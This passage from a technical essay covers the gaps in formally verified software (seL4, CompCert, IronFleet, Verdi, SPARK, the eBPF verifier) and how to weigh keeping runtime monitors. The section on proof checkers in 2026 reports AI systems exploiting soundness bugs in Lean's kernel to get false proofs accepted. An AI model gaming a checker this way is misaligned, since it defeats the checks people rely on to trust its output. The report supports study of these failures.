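The project still runs hundreds of tests on every code change. Some test the assumptions and the unverified configurations. Others run verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers wanted.

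Later in 2026, the project released version 17.0.0 after auditing the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover, and it thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. Developers had also discovered several of the faults fixed in version 16.0.0 while proving the configuration for mixing critical and less critical tasks, according to that version's release notes.

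### CompCert and the limits of a verified compiler

A compiler bug can break a program whose source code is correct. The CompCert project aimed to prevent this. Under its semantic preservation theorem, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source if the compiler finishes successfully and the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined. Reading past the end of an array is undefined in C, so the theorem doesn't cover programs that do this.

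The best test of CompCert came from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Testers compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. Fonseca and colleagues report that Csmith's developers tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, of which 11 were in CompCert. None of those 11 were in its verified optimisation passes, according to kirancodes.me. The seL4 project quotes Csmith's developers as saying that CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong code, after the equivalent of running one processor for about six years.

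After the random testing, researchers found two bugs in CompCert 2.4 while extending its proof to programs made of separately compiled files. In their example, one file sets a variable *x* to 1, writes 0 through a pointer and prints *x* + *x*. Another file defines the pointer so that it points to *x*. The program should print 0, but it printed 2. The compiler's analysis of read-only data was correct for a single-file program but wrong once the second file was linked, so the compiled program kept using the old value of *x*. The original theorem covered only programs compiled as a whole, but most large C programs are compiled file by file. Version 2.7, released in 2016, extended the formal account to separate compilation and linking.

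The other bug could occur in a single file. To convert a decimal number into a 64-bit integer, CompCert sometimes called a helper function, and its proof included an axiom that the helper was correct. If a programmer defined a function with the same name, and that function always returned 3, the compiled program converted 5.0 into 3. The proof checker accepted the proof because it does not test axioms.

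*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what could go wrong at each stage of compilation. Most of the early processing of the source text is unverified, although large parts of the parser and the type checker have been verified. Coq, the proof assistant, has had about one critical bug a year. A tool translates the verified Coq code into OCaml. In the last stages, unverified code expands some operations into several processor instructions and prints them as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into the final binary.

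Most of the bugs they describe come from this last part. In one version of the compiler, the printing code wrote the instruction "and" where the compiler had chosen "nand", its logical opposite. Programs rarely use that instruction, so testers took a long time to notice. More seriously, the code that expands an instruction for copying a block of memory tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same. On four processor families, CompCert could therefore produce wrong code that the assembler and linker accepted without reporting an error.

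Like the Ariane 4 conversion, some faults are harmless only as long as other parts of the system stay the same. The proof relies on a list of the registers that each expanded operation overwrites, and for several processors this list was incomplete. No wrong code seems to have resulted, because the compiler did not store lasting data in the missing registers. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a developer could have added a common optimisation, fully proved it correct, and still made the compiler generate wrong code.

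The usual remedy has been to extend verification to parts that were previously trusted. CompCert's developers added a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and verified handling of bit fields (small values packed into one machine word) in 2021. Monniaux and Boulmé also want to move the case distinctions behind the memory-copying bug into verified code. For some processors, the commercial tool Valex compares CompCert's output with the final binary, which removes the need to trust the assembler and linker.

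Joining two verified components can also leave a gap. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, has explained that the kernel's proof and CompCert's use different logics, and his team cannot be certain that both proofs give C the same meaning, so it does not simply compile the kernel with CompCert. Checking the output of an ordinary compiler against seL4's own model of C avoids that problem.

Regulated industries have nevertheless started to rely on CompCert's correctness theorem. In March 2026, CompCert was qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical flight software could count the use of the compiler itself as evidence of compliance with aviation software standards.

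### Sixteen bugs in three verified servers

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar keep copies of the same data on several computers, so the service survives if one fails. Their developers proved the difficult part correct, which is the protocol, the set of rules by which the computers agree on the data even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. Fonseca and colleagues read the source code and specifications, then ran the servers while a tool caused faults that can occur in real networks and file systems, such as duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes. They also tested whether a bug in one system appeared in the others. The 16 bugs were distributed as follows.

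| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The shim layer is the thin unverified code that connects the verified part of a system to the network and disk. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. Evidence from three systems is only suggestive, but this is what we would expect if proof removes bugs wherever developers apply it.

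One of Verdi's bugs came from a wrong assumption about the environment. Clients send requests to the server over TCP, a standard internet protocol that delivers data as a continuous stream. A read from that stream returns whatever data has arrived so far, which may be only part of a request. Verdi's shim was written as if one read always returned a whole request, so when the server received a fragment, it tried to decode it, raised an error and crashed. The fix was to collect the data in a buffer until the request was complete. The bug was outside the proved protocol, which begins with a decoded request.

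Other bugs in the layer did lasting damage. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, a temporary error while opening the snapshot file made a recovering server act as if the file did not exist, and it returned results as though nobody had ever stored anything.

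One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved part. A function that collects missing log entries calls itself once for each entry. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it needs.

The specification bugs did not affect how the servers behaved at the time. Client programs generally expect a replicated server to carry out each request exactly once, and IronFleet did so, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled exactly-once execution by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they did not understand the guarantee to include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

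IronFleet's verification tools had a more alarming fault. A build program read only the first message in the verifier's report, so it missed a later message about the prover crashing. As a result, it accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover crashed because a packaging mistake had combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

To see how unusual it was to find no protocol bugs in the verified systems, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They counted 555 bugs, including 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users. They attribute the difference in protocol bugs to redundancy, since a proved component can violate its specification only if a programmer makes a mistake and a matching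 flaw in the specification or verifier hides it. The shim layer lacks this second check, so a programmer's mistake alone can cause a bug there.

### Proof checkers under attack in 2026

Monniaux and Boulmé were not very worried about the critical bug found in Coq each year, because they assumed that CompCert's developers would not deliberately exploit one and thought it highly unlikely that anyone would do so by accident. That is reasonable when people write proofs in good faith, but AI systems now produce many proofs, and a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may exploit errors in the checker.

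On 25 July 2026, someone published an apparent formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Three days later, a researcher traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and expected more such cases.

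A second checker did not help in this case. In its note on the fix, Lean (2026) explains that Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and that Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. The new bug also worked against the checking method that Lean recommends for untrusted proofs, which the kernel bug fixed six days earlier had not affected. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more kernel errors, which AI systems had found in adversarial testing. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against someone who looks for a separate flaw in each checker.

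The fault that an AI agent found in Lean's runtime while testing the zlib rewrite was an integer overflow. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. When *n* was close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wrapped around to about 23, and the program then read a huge amount of data into that tiny space. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, so any program written in Lean could have inherited it, whatever had been proved about it.

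Such foundations matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 code libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that these proofs hold only for inputs under 64 MB and a modelled computer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of machine-written proof for the messaging program Signal. That proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people still have to trust.

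### Where runtime checks still help

These records support removing checks that only repeat what a proof has established. Such a check might still detect a memory bit flipped by a cosmic ray, but it runs on the same hardware and may fail with it.

Checks at the edge of the proof are much more useful, and they are often small. Checking that a request was complete would have prevented Verdi's crash, and checking that memory was mapped would have prevented the one in seL4. The interface code in the three servers was typically a few hundred lines, a tiny part of their trusted computing base. Version 16.0.0 of seL4 also focused on validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code.

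A monitor's usefulness depends on where it gets its information as well as which property it checks. A monitor inside Verdi's proved code that checked whether the protocol's steps followed the rules would have missed the lost snapshot, because the protocol correctly processed the data it received. A client that writes a value and later reads it back would have detected the loss. The proof appears to cover the property this client checks, but the result also depends on the disk, the network and the shim layer. A developer who removed the check because the property seemed proved would lose protection against most of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found.

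Even a simple monitor would have detected many of these faults. Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang, which a program that checks for missing replies can detect. But detection would not always have been enough to restore service. One of Verdi's bugs crashed the server each time it tried to recover from an incomplete log, so automatic restarts would have kept failing until an administrator repaired the file.

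The specification also limits which monitors a proof can replace. seL4's theorems cover which memory and resources a program can reach, but not what it does with that access. If a company lets an AI agent running on seL4 make payments, the proof may justify removing a monitor that looks for tampering with other programs' memory. The agent could still pay the wrong person, so the company would still need to check its payments.

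## Runtime checks dropped after proof in SPARK and Linux eBPF

SPARK and Linux eBPF, both widely used, leave out runtime checks that static analysis has found could never fail. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, and engineers use it for aircraft, railways and other critical software. eBPF lets people load small programs into the running Linux kernel. SPARK has a documented method for dropping checks safely, while eBPF has become one of the parts of the kernel with the most reported bugs.

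### How SPARK replaces checks with proofs

An Ada compiler adds checks to the programs it produces. One check tests whether a sum fits in its variable, another whether an index lies inside an array. If a check fails, the program raises an exception. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, estimates that these checks usually take about 10% of running time. The share can be much higher in code that runs many times.

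Removing the checks without a proof is dangerous. AdaCore's *Suppressing Checks* reproduces the Ada standard's rule that if a program reaches an error that a suppressed check would have detected, its execution becomes "erroneous". The language then no longer limits what the program may do, so it might continue with a wrong number or overwrite unrelated memory.

SPARK excludes the features of Ada that are hardest to analyse, such as unrestricted pointers. The GNATprove tool then tries to prove that no remaining operation can raise an unexpected exception. It typically proves 95% to 98% of the checks automatically, and engineers handle the rest with other provers or a written justification. They can then compile the program without any runtime checks and, according to AdaCore, get code about as fast as C.

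AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts* has a short example, a procedure that adds an amount, *Incr*, to a running total, *Total*. Let *L* be the largest integer that the variable can hold. The programmer writes a precondition, which every caller must satisfy:

*Incr* ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *Total* ≤ *L* − *Incr*

Adding *Incr* to both sides of the last inequality gives *Total* + *Incr* ≤ *L*, so the addition cannot overflow and its check is redundant. If the precondition were written as "*Total* + *Incr* ≤ *L*", evaluating it could itself cause an overflow. GNATprove also examines preconditions for errors of this kind.

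The proof holds only if the caller satisfies the precondition. GNATprove has to prove this for each call it analyses, but nothing guarantees it for callers outside the analysis. For a 32-bit integer, *L* is 2,147,483,647. Suppose a routine written in C passes 100 when the total is 2,147,483,600. The sum exceeds *L*, but the program continues because the check is suppressed.

AdaCore's solution is to suppress the checks inside the procedure but keep a runtime check of the precondition at its entrance. This single check can replace many, especially if the procedure contains a loop.

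### Conditions on unproved code and data

AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* lists the precondition among many assumptions. Unproved code that calls proved code must satisfy the proved code's preconditions. When proved code calls unproved code, the unproved code must return results that meet its contract and change only the variables that the contract names. Data from sensors, devices or other programs must be valid for its type, so a variable with a legal range of 1 to 10 must never contain 200. A proof that depends on an invalid value no longer holds. GNATprove does not check whether a program can run out of memory, so engineers have to calculate separately how much it needs.

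AdaCore's compiler has switches that add runtime checks for some of these conditions, such as whether the values passed to a procedure are valid. A developer can remove these assumption monitors by accident. According to GCC's *Run-Time Checks*, the switch that removes all the standard checks from a program also removes validity checks. Applying it to the whole program therefore removes checks that the proof does not replace, along with the redundant ones. Suppressing checks only inside proved procedures avoids this.

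GNATprove itself has a similar trap. Unless the programmer has marked a value as possibly invalid, the tool assumes that any explicit validity test on it succeeds. The code that handles a failed test may then look unreachable, and a developer might delete it.

Some assumptions come from the programmers. In one of AdaCore's examples, a procedure adds one to a clock counter. GNATprove cannot rule out an overflow, so the programmer adds a statement that the counter is below its maximum and explains that the device never runs long enough to reach 1,000 ticks. Ariane 5's engineers left conversions unprotected for similar reasons, but did not record them in the source code. In SPARK, the assumption appears next to the line that needs it, where anyone reusing the code in a longer-running device can find it if they look. AdaCore warns that such statements can easily introduce errors.

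*Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, from the chip company NVIDIA, goes through GNATprove's assumptions one by one to show how the company's development process satisfies them. For code in languages other than Ada, however, the process only adds an assumption of its own. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* assumes that such code obeys the contracts of any SPARK code that it calls or that calls it, so somebody still has to test or review it.

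### Unit proofs at Airbus

Airbus has used proofs to replace another kind of check, the unit test, which runs one function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the company's alternative, which it calls unit proof. Engineers write a function's requirements as preconditions and postconditions and its code in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the requirements for every permitted input. Airbus replaced some unit tests this way for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Total effort fell, mainly because maintenance became easier.

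DO-178C, the certification standard for aircraft software, allows this under DO-333, its supplement on formal methods. Developers who rely on tests must measure how much of the code the tests have run, because code that no test reached may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. This measure makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 sets four other objectives. Developers must prove each requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof. They must show that the requirements cover all input conditions and outputs. They must rule out unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs. Finally, they must use review or non-formal analysis to look for code that no requirement calls for.

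The proof concerns the C source, so Airbus also analyses the compiler's output to confirm that the proved properties still hold in the compiled code. It still tests the integrated software, including its timing and its behaviour on the real hardware.

This did not remove a runtime monitor. Unit tests finish before an aircraft enters service, so Airbus only replaced one static assurance with another. C compilers do not normally insert Ada's range and overflow checks, so there were none to drop. The case shows that certification authorities will accept a proof as evidence about code, but not that they would accept one in place of a monitor that works in flight.

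SPARK projects can also run contracts as checks during testing and leave them out of the final program, which comes closer to removing a monitor. According to AdaCore, Capgemini Engineering proved that its code for British military projects had no run-time errors, ran the contracts as checks during integration testing, and dropped unit testing. Military Embedded Systems recommends running the integration tests with and without the contracts and comparing the outputs. If they match, leaving the contracts out has probably not changed how the rest of the program behaves. The run with contracts also shows whether any of them failed.

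### How the eBPF verifier approves a program

eBPF began as a way to filter network packets. Companies now use it to distribute network traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. A program attaches to an event, such as the arrival of a packet, and runs inside the kernel whenever the event occurs. One stray write there can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. Linux therefore has a verifier, a static analyser that must approve each program before the kernel loads it. It runs on billions of devices, according to Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*.

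The verifier explores the paths a program could take and tracks the range of possible values for each variable. Suppose a program reads byte *i* of a 64-byte block. The verifier accepts the read if it establishes that *i* lies between 0 and 63 on every path, and rejects the program if *i* might be 64. After approval, Linux translates the program into machine instructions and runs it without checking *i* again. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the kernel does not isolate the program further. If the verifier has calculated the range wrongly and *i* is actually 128, the program reads memory it should never reach.

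This design is meant for speed, because a program that handles every incoming packet has little time for extra checks. eBPF also limits a program's length and gives it only 512 bytes of stack memory.

*SoK*, a 2025 survey by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, examines how well the arrangement works. In Linux 6.11, the verifier had more than 22,000 lines of code, 11 times as many as its first version. Syzbot, an automated system that tests the kernel with generated programs, has reported 325 memory-error bugs in eBPF since January 2016. According to Huang and colleagues, programs that the verifier had approved triggered all 325. More than half of the bugs date from 2023 or later, though better testing may explain part of that rise. Many of the bugs may also be useless to an attacker.

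The survey traces these failures to three weaknesses. First, some of the verifier's checks are wrong. To save time, it skips a path that looks equivalent to one it has already examined. In one case it failed to record that one value depended on another, and it skipped an unsafe path. Second, some checks are missing. The declarations of two kernel functions did not state the size of the memory block that a program passes to them, so the verifier could not check the size and let the programs through (it failed open, in the terms used earlier for monitors). Third, the verifier examines only the eBPF program, not the kernel code it calls.

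### Masking, permissions and proofs about the verifier

Kernel developers have since added some protection at run time. For *HIVE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) spent 80 person-days reading the verifier's source code. They describe a final stage that adds instructions to approved programs to defend against Spectre, an attack that exploits processors that execute instructions before confirming they are needed. Some of the added instructions force a value into a safe range, even during this early execution. Others are barriers, which make the processor wait. Neither kind provides a general second check on memory, and Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no such check if the verifier wrongly approves a program.

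Developers have also limited who can load programs. Linux 5.8, released in 2020, added a separate permission for this, called CAP_BPF. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) reports that kernel developers have rejected proposals to let unprivileged users load even verified programs. In effect, they have conceded that the verifier alone is not strong enough against hostile code. Huang and colleagues note that administrators can turn the restriction off, and that some vendors do so for convenience.

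CAP_BPF is also a coarse permission. Patel and colleagues explain that a process with CAP_BPF and a related permission for performance monitoring can observe every other process on the machine, and that Linux cannot confine CAP_BPF to one customer's container. Their tool, KrakenGuard, adds more static assurance rather than a runtime monitor. It runs outside the kernel and checks each program against a detailed policy before loading it. The policy can specify which kernel functions the program may call or which parts of a packet it may change. The analysis usually takes less than 30 seconds.

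Other researchers have tried to prove that the verifier is correct. *Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2023) presents Agni, a tool that turns the C code for tracking ranges into logical formulas. An automatic solver then searches for a case where the true result of an operation falls outside the range the verifier calculates. For example, if *a* is between 1 and 4 and *b* is between 2 and 3, the range for *a* + *b* must include everything from 3 to 7. Agni checked 16 versions of the kernel and found 27 previously unknown bugs, all of which developers had since fixed by accident in unrelated changes. It proved that range tracking was sound in version 5.19, then the latest. That proof covers roughly 2,100 lines of the verifier and none of the kernel functions that programs call.

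Keeping the proof up to date was hard. Agni had found that the code for six bitwise operations was wrong on its own, but a correction step shared by all operations kept the errors from affecting any real program. Kernel developers then made large changes to this shared step. Agni's running time grew from hours to weeks, and on the newest versions it did not finish. Shachnai and colleagues repaired the six operations so that each was correct on its own, which let them divide the proof into smaller parts and verify versions up to 6.8. The kernel's developers accepted the repairs. Anyone who drops a check because of such a proof has to repeat it whenever the verifier changes, and during this period that was sometimes impossible.

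### Why the results differ

Hostile use explains why errors in the eBPF verifier are so harmful, but not why there are so many. SPARK programs may face malicious data, but their proofs cover every possible value of it, and their programmers want the software to work, so they have no reason to search for mistakes in GNATprove. An attacker can write an eBPF program solely to exploit a mistake in the verifier, and can reliably exploit an error that honest programmers would almost never encounter. But Syzbot finds bugs with programs that come from a generator rather than an attacker, and restricting who may load programs leaves the bugs in place.

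The eBPF verifier's size and rate of change explain more of its own errors. In 2023, for example, developers added 595 lines to support one new kind of loop. But GNATprove is complicated too, and the difference in available time may matter more than the difference in size. GNATprove can take several hours to analyze a large program, and often runs overnight. The eBPF verifier has to decide while a live machine waits, so it skips paths. When the analysis is inconclusive, a SPARK engineer can add a contract, write a justification or leave the check switched on, whereas the eBPF verifier can only accept or reject the program. It rejects many harmless programs, so its developers keep extending it to accept more of them, and each extension can introduce new errors.

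The third explanation concerns helper functions, the ordinary kernel functions through which eBPF programs do most of their useful work. In the kernel's records for 2021 and 2022, Jia and colleagues counted 22 security-related bugs in the verifier and 18 in the helpers, so a perfect verifier would have left almost half of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of 60 published eBPF vulnerabilities since 2014, of which 36 came from the verifier and 24 from elsewhere. Many helpers are complex. Of the 249 in kernel version 5.18, just over half call at least 30 other kernel functions. The verifier is also supposed to stop programs from running too long, yet Jia and colleagues used a helper to keep an approved program running for 800 seconds.

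SPARK programs also call unproved code, but the contract states what each side must do, and developers can check it at run time. In eBPF, helper developers rely on the verifier to check what programs pass to helpers, but the verifier does not look inside the helpers. Huang and colleagues read every helper used by their sample of programs and found no memory-safety checks in any. This explanation is the most useful of the three for someone deciding whether to remove a check, because it applies even where nobody is hostile and the analyser has no bugs.

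Part of the contrast may exist because eBPF gets more scrutiny than SPARK. Automated tools test eBPF continuously and publish what they find, while much of the public information about SPARK comes from the company that sells it.

### Keeping checks where proof fails

Developers can keep only the checks that the analysis could not prove redundant, rather than keeping or dropping all of them. In SPARK these are usually the 2% to 5% that GNATprove does not prove automatically, minus any that engineers prove by hand. If all the checks add 10% to the running time and each takes about the same time, keeping one in twenty adds 0.5%. In practice the time is less evenly spread, since a single check in a frequently executed loop can take more time than hundreds elsewhere.

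Later proofs can also depend on the remaining checks, because GNATprove considers only runs that have passed every earlier check. If a program asserts the same condition twice, the tool may fail to prove the first assertion and still report the second as proved, since any run that reaches the second has passed the first. That is correct as long as the first check is there to stop the program. If a developer suppresses both checks, a run that violates the condition continues undetected. Developers can therefore safely delete the proved checks only if the unproved ones stay or have been properly justified.

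For eBPF, Huang and colleagues estimated how many checks this approach would need by running their own static analysis on 31 programs from the Linux kernel and 126 from BCC, a popular public collection. The analysis tested whether each memory operation stays inside its block, uses the right type of data, and occurs only while the block is in use. It could not prove between 1.62% and 3.74% of the operations safe, compared with 8.81% in a set of ordinary C programs. The estimate is a range because the analysis had no size information for some kernel data. Adding information from header files and from the definitions of shared data lowered the upper figure to 1.74%.

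An operation that is not provably safe may still be harmless, so the share of dangerous operations could be lower than one in fifty. The figures suggest that a few checks could cover every operation the analysis cannot prove safe. In earlier work on ordinary programs, Huang and colleagues report, the overhead of checking fell in proportion to the number of checks removed. They have so far only proposed selective checking for eBPF, and its overhead in a busy kernel is unknown.

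Selective checks cannot make up for a mistaken proof. In the path-skipping bug, the verifier approved the dangerous operation, so a system that checked only doubtful operations would have left it alone. Choosing the checks with a separate analysis, as Huang and colleagues did, would help because a dangerous operation would then go unchecked only if both tools missed it. Helpers would need their own checks. In the public programs, nearly 59% of the doubtful operations involved memory shared with the kernel, where confining the eBPF program to its own memory gives little protection.

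Zhang and colleagues argue for moving some protection from static analysis to run time. Their system, HIVE, drops the verifier's most complicated stage, which explores all paths through a program, and uses features of Arm processors to confine each program as it runs. They ran 161 existing programs this way and describe the performance as efficient compared with ordinary eBPF. Jia and colleagues would use the compiler for the Rust language to prevent memory errors and a timer to stop programs that run too long. With a timer, the kernel would not have to reject harmless programs just because an analyser cannot show that they stop.

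Any check that remains needs a safe response to failure. Stopping an eBPF program halfway may leave part of the kernel locked, so Jia and colleagues' design must release whatever the program was holding. A SPARK developer who keeps an unproved check has to decide what the aircraft should do if the check fails, because shutting down the software can destroy the vehicle, as it did on Ariane 5.

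## The value of a monitor in numbers, from the Sizewell B reactor

Anyone who drops a check because of a proof accepts some risk that the proof is wrong. Whether that is sensible depends on how large the risk is and how burdensome the check is. One method of estimating such risks developed from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose reactor has two protection systems. Both monitor the reactor for dangerous conditions, and either can shut it down.

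The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most one in 1,000 times the reactor needed it. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less and does not depend on software, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine these two kinds of claim into one reliability figure for the whole system.

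They call each protection system a channel. They measure the complex channel by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. For the simple channel they use the probability of non-perfection (pnp), the chance that it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect", even if it breaks some minor requirement. A program proved to meet its specification may still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong.

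Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of the pnp as the share of imperfect programs among all those that developers might have written for the same task with the same methods. This gives the probability a meaning even though any single finished program either has a critical fault or does not.

### Why two pfds cannot be multiplied

Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million only if their failures were independent. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that engineers cannot assume this. Some demands are harder than others, and if one channel fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

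Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of demands, which is 100 times the product of the two pfds. In general, the chance that both fail is that product plus the covariance of their difficulty, a measure of how far the same demands are hard for both. Assessors seldom know this covariance and cannot easily estimate it. The second channel in the example still prevents nine failures in ten, but testing each channel separately would not reveal that figure.

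### The bound for a possibly perfect channel

Let *a* be the pfd of the complex channel, A, and let *q* be the pnp of the simple channel, B. If A works on a given demand, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, the reactor also shuts down, whatever A does. The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make a deliberately harsh assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

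system pfd ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *a* × *q*

Multiplying *a* by *q* is valid because B either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand. If *a* and *q* are known, A's failure on a particular demand may suggest that the demand was hard, but it does not change the chance that B contains a fault. With *a* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, the reactor's protection fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

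The harsh assumption can make the bound much too pessimistic. In the example with hard and easy demands, both channels certainly have faults, so *q* is 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without B, even though B prevents most of A's failures.

### How a shared mistake undoes the product

The derivation above treats *a* and *q* as known, so it deals only with what Littlewood and Rushby call aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. An example is the uncertainty about the next toss of a coin known to be fair, which no further study of the coin can reduce. An assessor also has epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, like someone who does not know whether the coin is fair but can learn more by tossing it many times. The assessor has to estimate both *a* and *q*, and the two estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers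 misunderstood what the reactor needs, and that B has the same flaw.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the engineers understood the reactor correctly, in which case *a* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01. If they misunderstood it, A always fails and B is certainly imperfect, so *a* and *q* are both 1. The assessor's average estimates are about 0.011 for *a* and 0.020 for *q*. The correct bound is the average of *a* × *q* across the two cases, which is just over 0.01, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor. Multiplying the two averages instead gives about 0.0002, which understates the risk by a factor of about 46.

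Littlewood and Rushby therefore count this doubt separately. If *C* is the probability of a mistake common to both channels, and *a* and *q* now describe the channels without one, then

system pfd ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *q*

British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common faults. With *C* at that level, *a* = 10⁻³ and *q* = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ shrinks their product a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but only halves the bound. Beyond this point, a better proof of B lowers the bound very little, and the effort should go into checking the assumptions both channels share.

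### Later refinements

Putting a single number on *C* is hard, and later work tries to avoid it. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) requires only assessors' confidence in each estimate, not how the estimates are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that *a* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *q* is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸, because the two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to 15%.

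*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) shows how much that remaining doubt can matter. In its example, an assessor is 95% confident that *a* is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *q* is below 10⁻². The average pfd could still be as high as 0.05, because the assessor has not ruled out a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that *a* is no worse than 10⁻³ and *q* no worse than 10⁻¹, the worst average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The worst average here depends far more on these outer limits than on the confident estimates.

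Zhao and colleagues also replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd so small that the channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor might make 100 demands on its protection in 50 years, and a pfd of about 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that none of them fails. Quasi-perfection is easier to support than strict perfection, since no one can tell from failure-free operation whether a program is perfect or almost never fails. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) continues the research on such worst-case estimates, deriving the lowest probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of statistical problems instead of just one.

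### A rule for removing a monitor

At Sizewell B, the simple channel that might be perfect was the backup. A developer who is thinking of removing a monitor usually has a verified primary system that might be perfect and a fallible monitor. The mathematics still applies, because it needs only one channel that may be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby observe that a monitor is redundant if the safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe enough) is sound. The monitor is there to protect against flaws in that argument, so its value depends on how likely those flaws are.

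They do not propose a rule for removal. The one below is only an illustration that builds on their work, and its figures are invented. It uses four quantities:

- *q* is the pnp of the verified primary system.
- *f* is the chance that the primary system fails on a given demand if it is imperfect.
- *m* is the share of those failures that the monitor misses.
- *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody stops.

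The primary system fails on a fraction *q* × *f* of demands, a formula that Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, gives for any single program. Without a monitor, the expected loss per demand is *q* × *f* × *L*. With one, it is *q* × *f* × *m* × *L*. The difference is what the monitor saves, so removal is justified when

*q* × *f* × (1 − *m*) × *L* < the monitor's cost per demand, including false alarms

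With *q* = 0.01, *f* = 0.0001, *m* = 0.1 and *L* = $10 million, the monitor saves $9 per demand. If it costs $0.025 per demand, it is worth 360 times its price, and removing it would make sense only if *q* were below about 0.000028. The table shows how this limit changes when only one input changes.

| Change to the example | Removal needs *q* below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000028 |
| The monitor misses no failures | 0.000025 |
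| The monitor misses 99% of failures | 0.0025 |
| The loss is $10,000 | 0.028 |
| An imperfect system fails on every demand | 0.0000000028 |

The exact miss rate hardly matters unless the monitor misses nearly everything. That can happen when it shares the primary system's mistake, like a dose monitor that reads the same wrong label as the pump. The value of *f* matters much more. But *f* describes random demands, and an attacker who has found a fault can trigger it at will, so the last row may be realistic for a system with hostile users.

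The rule also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10. A large insurer might accept that, but a small company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt should not. Many people would reject the calculation when the losses are deaths.

### Whether anyone can support such a *q*

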